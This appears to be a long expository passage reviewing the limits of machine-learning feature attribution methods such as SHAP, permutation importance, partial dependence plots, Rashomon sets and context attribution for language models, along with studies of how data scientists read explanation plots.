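In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define several ways a feature can be irrelevant, such as having no effect on the model's output near the case or adding no information beyond the other features. They argue that none of these definitions is universally correct, and that researchers shouldn't benchmark methods against each other unless the methods use the same definition.

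This matters because the two criticisms of SHAP imply different mistakes in the same example. In the Boolean switch at $(1, 1, 1)$, the SHAP values are 0 for the switch variable $x_1$, 0.375 for $x_2$ and 0.125 for $x_3$. By Amoukou and Brunel's standard, the mistake is the 0.125, because the model doesn't use $x_3$ here. Huang and Marques-Silva count $x_3$ as relevant and deserving of some credit, so by their standard the mistake is the 0 for $x_1$.

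The logical critics have since narrowed their objection. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva instead blame SHAP's use of the expected prediction as the value of a set of features. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected prediction with a value based on logical explanations. *The Explanation Game* (2025) considers scores from both SHAP and an alternative tool, nuSHAP.

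A simple rule of this kind gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the four-feature example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would get ⅓ each and $x_4$ would get 0, as the critics want. In the original switch example, $a$ would get ⅔, and $c$ and $s$ would get ⅙ each. This wouldn't satisfy Amoukou and Brunel, because although the switch now gets credit, the unused feature $c$ does too.

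The logical approach needs no baseline, but it has its own version of the neighbourhood problem. A guarantee has to hold for every possible input, including combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. For a model with numerical outputs, the user also has to choose how much the prediction may change before it counts as different.

Logical scores can also take a great deal of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks and suggests other measures based on the Shapley value. But it points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case, and computer scientists generally believe none exists. Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would be at least as hard to compute, because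 computing it would also show which features are relevant.

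## Do attributions describe the model or the world?

A clinician who asks which features a heart-disease model relies on often wants to learn about heart disease. An attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead the clinician, because three questions are easily confused: what the model computes, which features carry information about the outcome, and which features would change the outcome if someone altered them. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019), Zhao and Hastie make a similar distinction, which they take from a 2002 paper by Jiang and Owen.

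In their simplest example, a teacher uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The model depends on the grade, and the grade carries information about study time. But giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how many hours she studied.

### A feature that carries no information on its own

Suppose one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a fan, and a second microphone records only the hum. The task is to recover the voice. Call the voice $s$ and the hum $n$, and let them be independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

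$$a = s + n \qquad\qquad b = n \qquad\qquad y = s$$

The model $f = a - b$ predicts $y$ perfectly. Shuffling $b$ replaces the hum $n$ with an unrelated value $n'$, so the error becomes $n - n'$. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, so the permutation importance of $b$ is 2. Yet $b$ is uncorrelated with $y$, and nobody could predict the voice from the hum alone.

| Question | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
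| How much does the model's error rise if we shuffle the feature? | 4 | 2 |
| How much of the variance of $y$ can the feature predict alone? | 50% | 0% |
| How much does the error rise if we retrain without the feature? | 1 | 0.5 |
| How much does $y$ change if we edit the recording? | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call $b$ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. Without $b$, the best prediction is $a/2$, which has an error of 0.5. The retraining test uses only real cases, so $b$'s credit doesn't come from unrealistic inputs. If the hum had a variance of 100, the permutation scores would be 202 for $a$ and 200 for $b$, making $b$ look almost as important as $a$.

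In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a similar pair of features in a two-class problem. They show that permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor some importance when the noise in the two features is correlated. In the microphone example, when the voice is silent and $a = b = 1$, marginal SHAP gives 1 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and −0.25 if the signals are normally distributed.

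Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably help. In Wilming and colleagues' setting, permutation importance always ranks the informative feature higher, but the model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice as large. An earlier benchmark with 64 features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present.

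The methods that gave the suppressor zero all use the correlations in the data. One comes from a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, who replaced each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Here the output is $s$, so the covariance is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Neuroscientists now use this correction routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because a decoder can put weight on a brain area with no relevant signal to cancel noise from elsewhere. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with almost the same two-feature example as above.

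With this correction, even a feature that the model ignores gets a nonzero covariance if it is correlated with the output. An auditor therefore can't use the result to tell whether a lender's model uses a prohibited feature.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This definition suits a scientist looking for features that are individually related to a disease, but it fails when features are informative only together. For example, suppose $y$ is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise. Each coin is independent of $y$, so neither counts as important, although together they determine $y$. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear cases need further work and clearer definitions.

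*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations may also recommend changing a suppressor, even though this cannot affect the real outcome. For example, turning down the recording $b$ raises the model's estimate of the voice but doesn't make the speaker any louder.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

Under some conditions, a partial dependence plot does show what would happen if someone changed a feature. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula for the plot is the same as a formula that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data:

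$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = v)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = v,\ X_{-j} = x]\; dP(x)$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set feature $j$ to $v$ for everyone. The right side averages the expected outcome over the other features, as a partial dependence plot does with the model's predictions.

Pearl's formula holds if the other features meet the "back-door" condition, which has two parts:

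1. Feature $j$ does not cause any of the other features.
2. The other features block every back-door path between feature $j$ and the outcome. Roughly, they account for all the common causes of the two.

Including more features doesn't always help meet the second part of the back-door condition, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create an association between them. The model also has to predict the expected outcome well, including for rare combinations of features, where it may be extrapolating. Zhao and Hastie stress that checking the back-door condition takes knowledge of the subject.

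A hidden common cause is enough to make a partial dependence plot misleading. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers drink coffee. Smokers have a 10% risk of a lung disease and non-smokers 2%, and coffee has no effect on it. Among coffee drinkers, 80% smoke, so their average risk is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4\%$. Among the others it is 3.6%. If coffee drinking is a model's only feature, the plot rises from 3.6% to 8.4%. The plot describes the model correctly, but giving up coffee would not protect anyone. If the model also included smoking and fitted the data well, the plot for coffee would be flat.

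The condition also fails if the model includes effects of the outcome. Molnar and colleagues simulated five features and an outcome with a known causal structure, in which every causal link had a coefficient of 1. Their linear model had an $R^2$ of 0.943. Its five coefficients were all between 0.32 and 0.35 in size, negative for $x_3$ and positive for the rest, even though $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ don't cause the outcome. One would expect weights of about ⅓ if $x_4$ and $x_5$ were effects of the outcome and $x_3$ were another cause of $x_4$. In that case $x_1 + x_2$, $x_4 - x_3$ and $x_5$ would be three equally good estimates of the outcome, and the best prediction would be their average. Feature $x_3$ would be a suppressor. The weights also understate the effects of the two real causes, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise the outcome by at least 1, but its partial dependence plot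 has a slope of only 0.33.

If the feature affects the outcome through other features in the model, the plot leaves out that part of the effect. Zhao and Hastie show this with the Boston housing data. In the raw data, homes far from the city's employment centres cost more. But in the ICE curves of a random forest, which hold the other features fixed, greater distance lowers the predicted price, mostly for homes very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay for a short commute, but that central districts have other drawbacks, such as more crime. The ICE curves would suit a home buyer comparing two otherwise similar districts, but a planner would need a curve that includes the effect through other features.

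*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effect of changing one feature on the model's output while all other features keep their original values. It also proposes a "total dependence plot", which lets the other features respond to the change. This plot requires a causal model of how the features affect each other, and it still describes the model's output, which may not change in the same way as the real outcome.

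Zhao and Hastie offer their causal readings as hypotheses. When they plotted Boston house prices against air pollution, three kinds of tree-based model all showed prices changing little until pollution was fairly high, then dropping. To read this as causal, they had to assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features and that those features account for all the confounding. They leave open whether the drop is real. In a second dataset, on the fuel economy of cars, the three kinds of model disagreed on whether acceleration raised or lowered the prediction.

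### Why equally accurate models disagree

Models can disagree in this way even if they predict equally well, because correlated features can stand in for each other. Suppose that two thermometers measure the temperature of the same tank. The true temperature has a variance of 1, and each reading has its own independent error with a variance of 0.02. Any weighted average $wa + (1-w)b$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, predicts the temperature with an $R^2$ of 98% to 99%:

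| Weight on $a$ | Mean squared error | Importance of $a$ | Importance of $b$ | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each score is correct for its own model. But an engineer who trained only the model in the last row might conclude that thermometer $b$ carries no information about the temperature.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* by studying all the good models at once. They choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The "Rashomon set" contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's:

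$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance of a feature among these models. Fisher and colleagues mostly express importance as the loss after shuffling the feature divided by the loss before, but the idea is the same if we subtract the losses instead.

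If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so one can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on it. With a tolerance of 0.01 above the best model, the range for each thermometer is 0 to 2, so the engineer can't tell from the data which one matters. The range for the pair is 2 to 2, so every good model relies on the pair.

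Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the system, so they used public records from Broward County, Florida, to find models that predicted its scores well. They then calculated how much these models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

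The range can be hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel-based models but left neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good sparse tree, so one can read the lowest and highest importance directly from the list.

A separate range for each feature also doesn't show how the features trade off. Two ranges of 0 to 2 would be compatible with a good model that ignores both thermometers, but no such model exists. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this by recording the importance of all the features together for each good model, which shows that when one thermometer scores 0 the other scores 2. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range gives the possible values without estimating the feature's importance, and finds that importance measures computed over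 a Rashomon set can be unstable.

Good models sometimes agree on which features matter. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets that span several kinds of model, and in one of its tasks the importance scores agreed across them. In the same task, a set containing only decision trees included some that predicted worse than a constant guess and gave some features negative importance. How far the range of importance scores can be trusted therefore depends on the criterion for including models in the set.

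Rankings can also differ for reasons unrelated to the Rashomon effect. In *Early detection of type 2 diabetes mellitus using machine learning-based prediction models*, a record of earlier high blood sugar ranked first in three of four models but outside the top ten in the fourth, which was built with LightGBM software. By default, LightGBM scores a feature by how often the trees split on it. A tree can split on a yes-or-no feature only once along any branch, so the feature can score low even if that split matters a great deal. If the study used the default, the low ranking may reflect the scoring rule more than the model.

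Fisher and colleagues hope that studying many good models will reveal something about the process that generated the data. This works for the thermometers, but importance in every good model doesn't establish association or causation. In the microphone example, the importance of the hum, $b$, is above 1.5 in every linear model with an error of at most 1% of the variance of $y$. Every good linear model therefore relies on $b$, even though $b$ is uncorrelated with $y$.

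### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino compared attributions directly with the process that generated the data. Their views are not necessarily those of the Bank.

They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in the first dataset and correlated in the second, which was meant to resemble credit or economic data and had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, with a few much stronger correlations. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. They compared each method's ranking of the features with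 the ranking of the true coefficients, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. With independent features, it was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, its medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest coefficients dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no effect took its place.

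The reported figures cover the top ten features. If those ten are ranked among themselves, an agreement of 0.8 means that a feature is typically about two places from its correct rank. An agreement of 0.3 means it is between three and four places off, compared with about four for a random order, so rankings at the lower end of the range are almost useless for deciding which of the ten matters most.

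Cickovic and Serafino attribute the fall to correlation, but their results don't separate the ways correlation could cause it. One way is through extrapolation. This probably explains part of the fall for the forest and the boosted trees, since earlier simulations found that forests inflate the importance of correlated features. It can't explain a fall for the linear regression, because the true relationship is linear and the fitted model extrapolates it correctly.

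Estimation error is another possibility, but it should be small for the linear regression. With 50,000 rows and features of variance 1, the typical error in a coefficient is about 0.004 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the other features explained 90% of a feature's variance, the error would rise to about 0.014 times that standard deviation. Errors of that size could swap features with nearly equal coefficients, but they couldn't move one of the top three far down the list unless the noise was very large. The other models can spread an effect over correlated features in more ways, so their errors could be much larger.

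The remaining possibility is that the true coefficients are the wrong standard for judging the attributions. Permutation importance depends on a feature's variance as well as its coefficient, so the two rankings agree only if the features have similar variances. The near-perfect results with independent features suggest that those features did, but it is unclear from the post whether the correlated features did too. The SHAP version also matters. Conditional SHAP is supposed to share credit among correlated features, and common software for tree models uses a partly conditional version when the user supplies no background data.

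The coefficients also describe the simulated world, whereas the methods describe the trained models. If a forest uses a correlated substitute in place of a feature with a large coefficient, an attribution that ranks the substitute higher is correct about the forest, but Cickovic and Serafino would count it as a mistake. Their results are good evidence against reading a ranking as a list of what drives the outcome, but weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models.

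The true function is known, so further experiments could separate these causes. Applying the four methods to the true function instead of a trained model would remove extrapolation and estimation error, so any remaining disagreement would come from the methods' definitions or from sampling noise. Comparing each trained model's predictions with the true function on real rows and on shuffled rows would show how much less accurate the model is when it extrapolates.

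## Do the same limits apply to language models?

The models in the previous sections take a fixed list of features, such as age and income. A language model takes a text of any length, so we must decide what counts as a feature before we can compute an attribution. Attributions for text depend on the choice of neighbourhood just as before. The other two limits also apply, but in a different form. Unrealistic inputs are now broken or incomplete texts, and the sign of a score is easier to interpret but has a narrower meaning.

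### What counts as a feature

The smallest feature is usually a token, which is a word or part of a word, but a feature can also be a sentence or a passage. Passages are a natural choice for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt.

Choosing whether to delete single sentences or whole documents can change the attribution. Suppose a report states a company's revenue in two sentences, and a model uses the report to answer a question about revenue. Deleting either sentence leaves the other, so each sentence gets a score near zero. Deleting the report removes both, so the report gets a high score.

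The user of an attribution method must also choose which unit of the output to explain. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The method can measure how deleting part of the input changes the probability of the whole answer, of one sentence, or of a single token such as a date.

### Deleting words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, asked a question-answering model "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying passage named the practice grounds of two teams. The model answered correctly, with a confidence of 0.90 in where the answer began. Deleting "Broncos" left "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", which is ungrammatical and omits the team, but the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.92. When only "Where did practice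 Super?" remained, its confidence was 0.93.

Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the word that seemed to matter least to the model's answer, as long as that answer stayed the same. Questions from this dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions but only 32 on the shortened ones. Feng and colleagues attribute this result to a fault in the model. A leave-one-out test, which deletes one word at a time, would correctly show that "Broncos" mattered little to the model's answer. After they trained the model further to be uncertain about shortened questions, the same procedure left about five words on average, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

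Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the attributions also become less reliable, because predictions on unfamiliar text, like those on unrealistic table rows, depend partly on chance details of training. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an analyst might replace the word with a special mask token. The model never saw that token in training, so the attribution compares the prediction for a real word with an arbitrary one.

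Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. The removed words were the same each time, but the loss of accuracy differed. For BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask token. The researchers then added texts with most of their words removed to the training data. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points, lowered it by 0.7 points on normal texts, and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Much of the original loss therefore probably occurred because the models had not been trained on such texts. But retraining produces a different model, and someone who uses a company's model over the internet usually can't retrain it.

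*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to masking, which it treats as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaces words with fluent alternatives that another model generates. Evaluations of attribution methods were consistent across different generators, but not across simpler ways of replacing tokens. According to the paper, this is especially important for models that people use without further training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the model's output scores, which many commercial services don't reveal.

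*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation or words with little meaning, such as articles and other common function words, lowered the accuracy of several language models, especially on questions about long texts. This could be because the models use what was deleted or because the altered text was unfamiliar, and accuracy alone can't show which.

Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, although it can leave a "he" or "this" that refers to nothing. Sentence-level attributions should therefore be less affected by unfamiliar inputs. It is unclear how much this problem affects current models, which are much larger than BERT and were trained on far more irregular text.

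### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the idea behind LIME to the documents in a model's prompt. They want to find which parts of these documents led the model to a particular statement, a task they call context attribution. Each part is a "source", usually a sentence. The method has four steps:

1. Generate an answer from the full text.
2. Delete a random subset of the sources. All subsets are equally likely, so each source has an even chance of staying.
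3. Calculate the probability that the model would give the original answer from the remaining text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times, and fit a linear model to the results with the Lasso.

The linear model predicts the log-odds of the original answer:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the source's attribution. The Lasso suits the task because an answer often depends on only a few sources.

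ContextCite has no kernel width, but it still has a neighbourhood, which is every possible subset of the text's sentences, weighted equally. In one of the paper's examples, the text has 98 sentences, and a random subset almost always leaves out between 34 and 64 of them. The scores therefore mainly describe how the model responds when about half the text is missing, whereas leave-one-out scores describe how it responds when the text is nearly complete.

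ContextCite did well in its original tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to answer questions and summarise news, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 altered copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. The random deletions resemble the half-empty texts used to fit the scores, while the other test removes a few sources from the full text, so the two measures together are more convincing than either alone. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the text, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

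*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also supports linear surrogates, saying that they often predict the effects of deletions well. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) extends five attribution methods by also tracing influence through the text the model has already generated. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the extended versions beat the plain ones in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average. The extension therefore helps, but a relative gain doesn't show that the attributions are accurate enough to rely on.

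### Two passages with the same fact

ContextCite's linear model assumes that the effects of the sources add up. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and either is enough for the model to answer. The log-odds of the answer are 4 (a probability of 98%) if at least one passage is present and −4 (2%) if neither is. For comparison, suppose that another question needs both passages, so that the log-odds are 4 only if both are present and −4 otherwise. Without the Lasso penalty, the scores for each passage are:

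| | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Effect of deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Both passages are needed | 8 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, leave-one-out makes both passages look irrelevant. ContextCite gives each passage half the score it would get as the only source of the fact. It also gives the same scores in both rows, so a reader can't tell whether losing one passage would matter. Shapley values have the same problem, since they too would be 4 in every case.

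The neighbourhood also affects these scores. If ContextCite kept each passage 90% of the time instead of 50%, its scores would be 0.8 in the first row and 7.2 in the second, close to the leave-one-out values. With more copies of a fact, the total credit shrinks as well as each copy's share. Five copies would get 0.5 each under the normal settings, and the Lasso penalty could reduce them all to zero.

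Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. In about 20% of the questions in their main sample, the document repeated a required fact outside the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence. They then took questions that four models had answered correctly from six pages, with at least one copy of the fact among them. They hid either the listed location or every copy they had found:

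| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, listed location hidden | Still correct, all copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

So for 41 to 56% of these answers, hiding one location would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a preset check because some facts were still visible elsewhere on the pages, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

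Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B. The listed evidence had an average best rank of 2.7 when it was the only copy and 13.0 when there were other copies. With other copies present, it got about a third of the usual score, and all the copies together got about the score of a single copy on its own. This is close to what the example predicts for two or three copies.

Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether an answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among overlapping sources with Shapley values. But it has a language model judge how well each source supports the answer, so a source can get credit even if the answering model ignored it. *SPEX* (2025) instead models combinations of features directly. It outperforms LIME and other additive methods on faithfulness, which is evidence that additive scores miss some of a model's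 behaviour.

### When the model already knows the answer

A fact the model memorised in training acts like another copy that the analyst can't delete. In the example, the log-odds would stay at 4 whatever the analyst deleted, so both methods would give every passage a score of 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would read this as a sign that the answer came from memory, but the model might still have used the passages.

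In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They changed a number in the passages, usually a date, to a false value and asked the question again. If the model reported the false value, they concluded that it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify.

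They then checked whether ten measures could identify the answers that came from memory. These are some of the results, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing:

| What the method removes | Where it measures the change | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| all passages | the token with the disputed value | 0.70–0.88 |
| all passages | the whole sentence | 0.62–0.75 |
| one passage at a time | the whole sentence | 0.54–0.67 |
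| random subsets (ContextCite, Qwen2.5-7B only) | the whole sentence | 0.51 |

The smaller output unit helped because a sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one contains the disputed value. But a user wouldn't know in advance which token to check. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer instead, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Even the best measure mostly detected what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. An attribution near zero would therefore poorly predict what happens if a passage changes.

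The test's results also depend on the choice of neighbourhood, which here means how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when dates moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Altered passages can also be unrealistic. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the output gave the false value but also included the original one and a comment that the source seemed wrong.

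*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to distinguish answers drawn from the supplied passages from those the model had memorised. The method converts the positive scores of $k$ passages into shares and counts a passage as used if its share is at least $1/k$. If any score is positive, at least one passage must reach this threshold, so a tiny chance effect could make a memorised answer look as if it came from a passage.

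### What the sign means for text

ContextCite always compares including a source with leaving it out. A positive score means that including the source makes the original answer more likely on average. This comparison avoids the earlier problem with SHAP, where a feature below its mean gets a misleading sign.

But the score doesn't show what would happen if the source contained something different, such as another date. Opposite effects can still cancel. If a sentence raises the log-odds by 2 when another sentence is present and lowers them by 2 when it is absent, its score is 0.

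The original problem remains for features inside the model, which take numerical values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested 116 such features with a linear model. Global SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effects but −0.05 with their direction, while the linear model's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

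### Replacing a model's internal activations

Researchers also study language models by changing their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They might replace part of the activations for one sentence with the corresponding part for another and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. This can create combinations that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle. They found departures from natural activations with three common techniques, but noted that some are harmless because later layers ignore them.

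Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often successful replacements depend on neuron activity outside the normal range. They forced neurons in later layers back into that range and checked how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful replacements depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only with a technique that deliberately avoided the directions that normally carry the relevant information.

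The method is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, as in a table with a shuffled column. So the true rates could be higher than Liu and Chen's figures.

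## Do people treat explanations as evidence or as fact?

An attribution affects a decision only if someone reads it and acts on it. Studies of how people use attributions often treat three outcomes as one: how confident people are in the model, how often they agree with it, and how accurate their final decisions are.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and a model gets 80 right. If explanations persuade the doctor to accept every prediction, the doctor's confidence and agreement with the model rise, and accuracy rises to 80%. If the doctor also accepts every prediction from a faulty model that gets only 60 right, confidence and agreement stay high, but accuracy drops to 60%. A study that uses only an accurate model can't show whether the doctor is weighing the explanations or has stopped checking.

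A limitation of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is that participants saw only correct advice, so anyone who agreed with it was also right. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could lower people's performance.

### How data scientists read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on models that predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000. Five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so plots of the curves show the whole model. The researchers had added common faults to the data, and they asked participants about the affected features. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test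 further.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included as two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit a current model | 10 |
| 20 misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

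Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. This overstates how much the tools helped, because people could spot the last two problems by thinking about the question, without reading a plot closely. Participants noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, or about one fault per person. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

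The replaced ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant saw it and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP plot, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the plot both relied on the faulty data, so they were bound to agree.

In a larger survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. They randomly assigned each person to SHAP or the GAM, and to normal or altered plots. The altered plots had rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

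People who saw altered plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did respond to the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, only 18% gave it a low rating for deployment and 14% were neutral. Many relied on their experience with similar accuracy figures or simply on the fact that there were charts. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the altered explanations.

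The GAM users read their plots more accurately and with less mental effort than the SHAP users. This is some evidence in favour of simpler explanations, although the two groups were looking at different models. Neither part of the study had a group without plots, so the results can't show whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. They do show that people can lose confidence in a model and still decide to use it.

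### Choosing between explanations that disagree

A data scientist who doubts one explanation can try another method, but it may give a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't expect the numbers to match.

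Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on tables, news texts and images. They increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, so random variation was not the main cause of any disagreement. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, in 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

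Some of the measures need a comparison with chance. The COMPAS data had seven features, and one measure was the overlap between two methods' top five. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three features, or 60%, and random lists would share 71% on average. A fairly high overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed. This is expected, because the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

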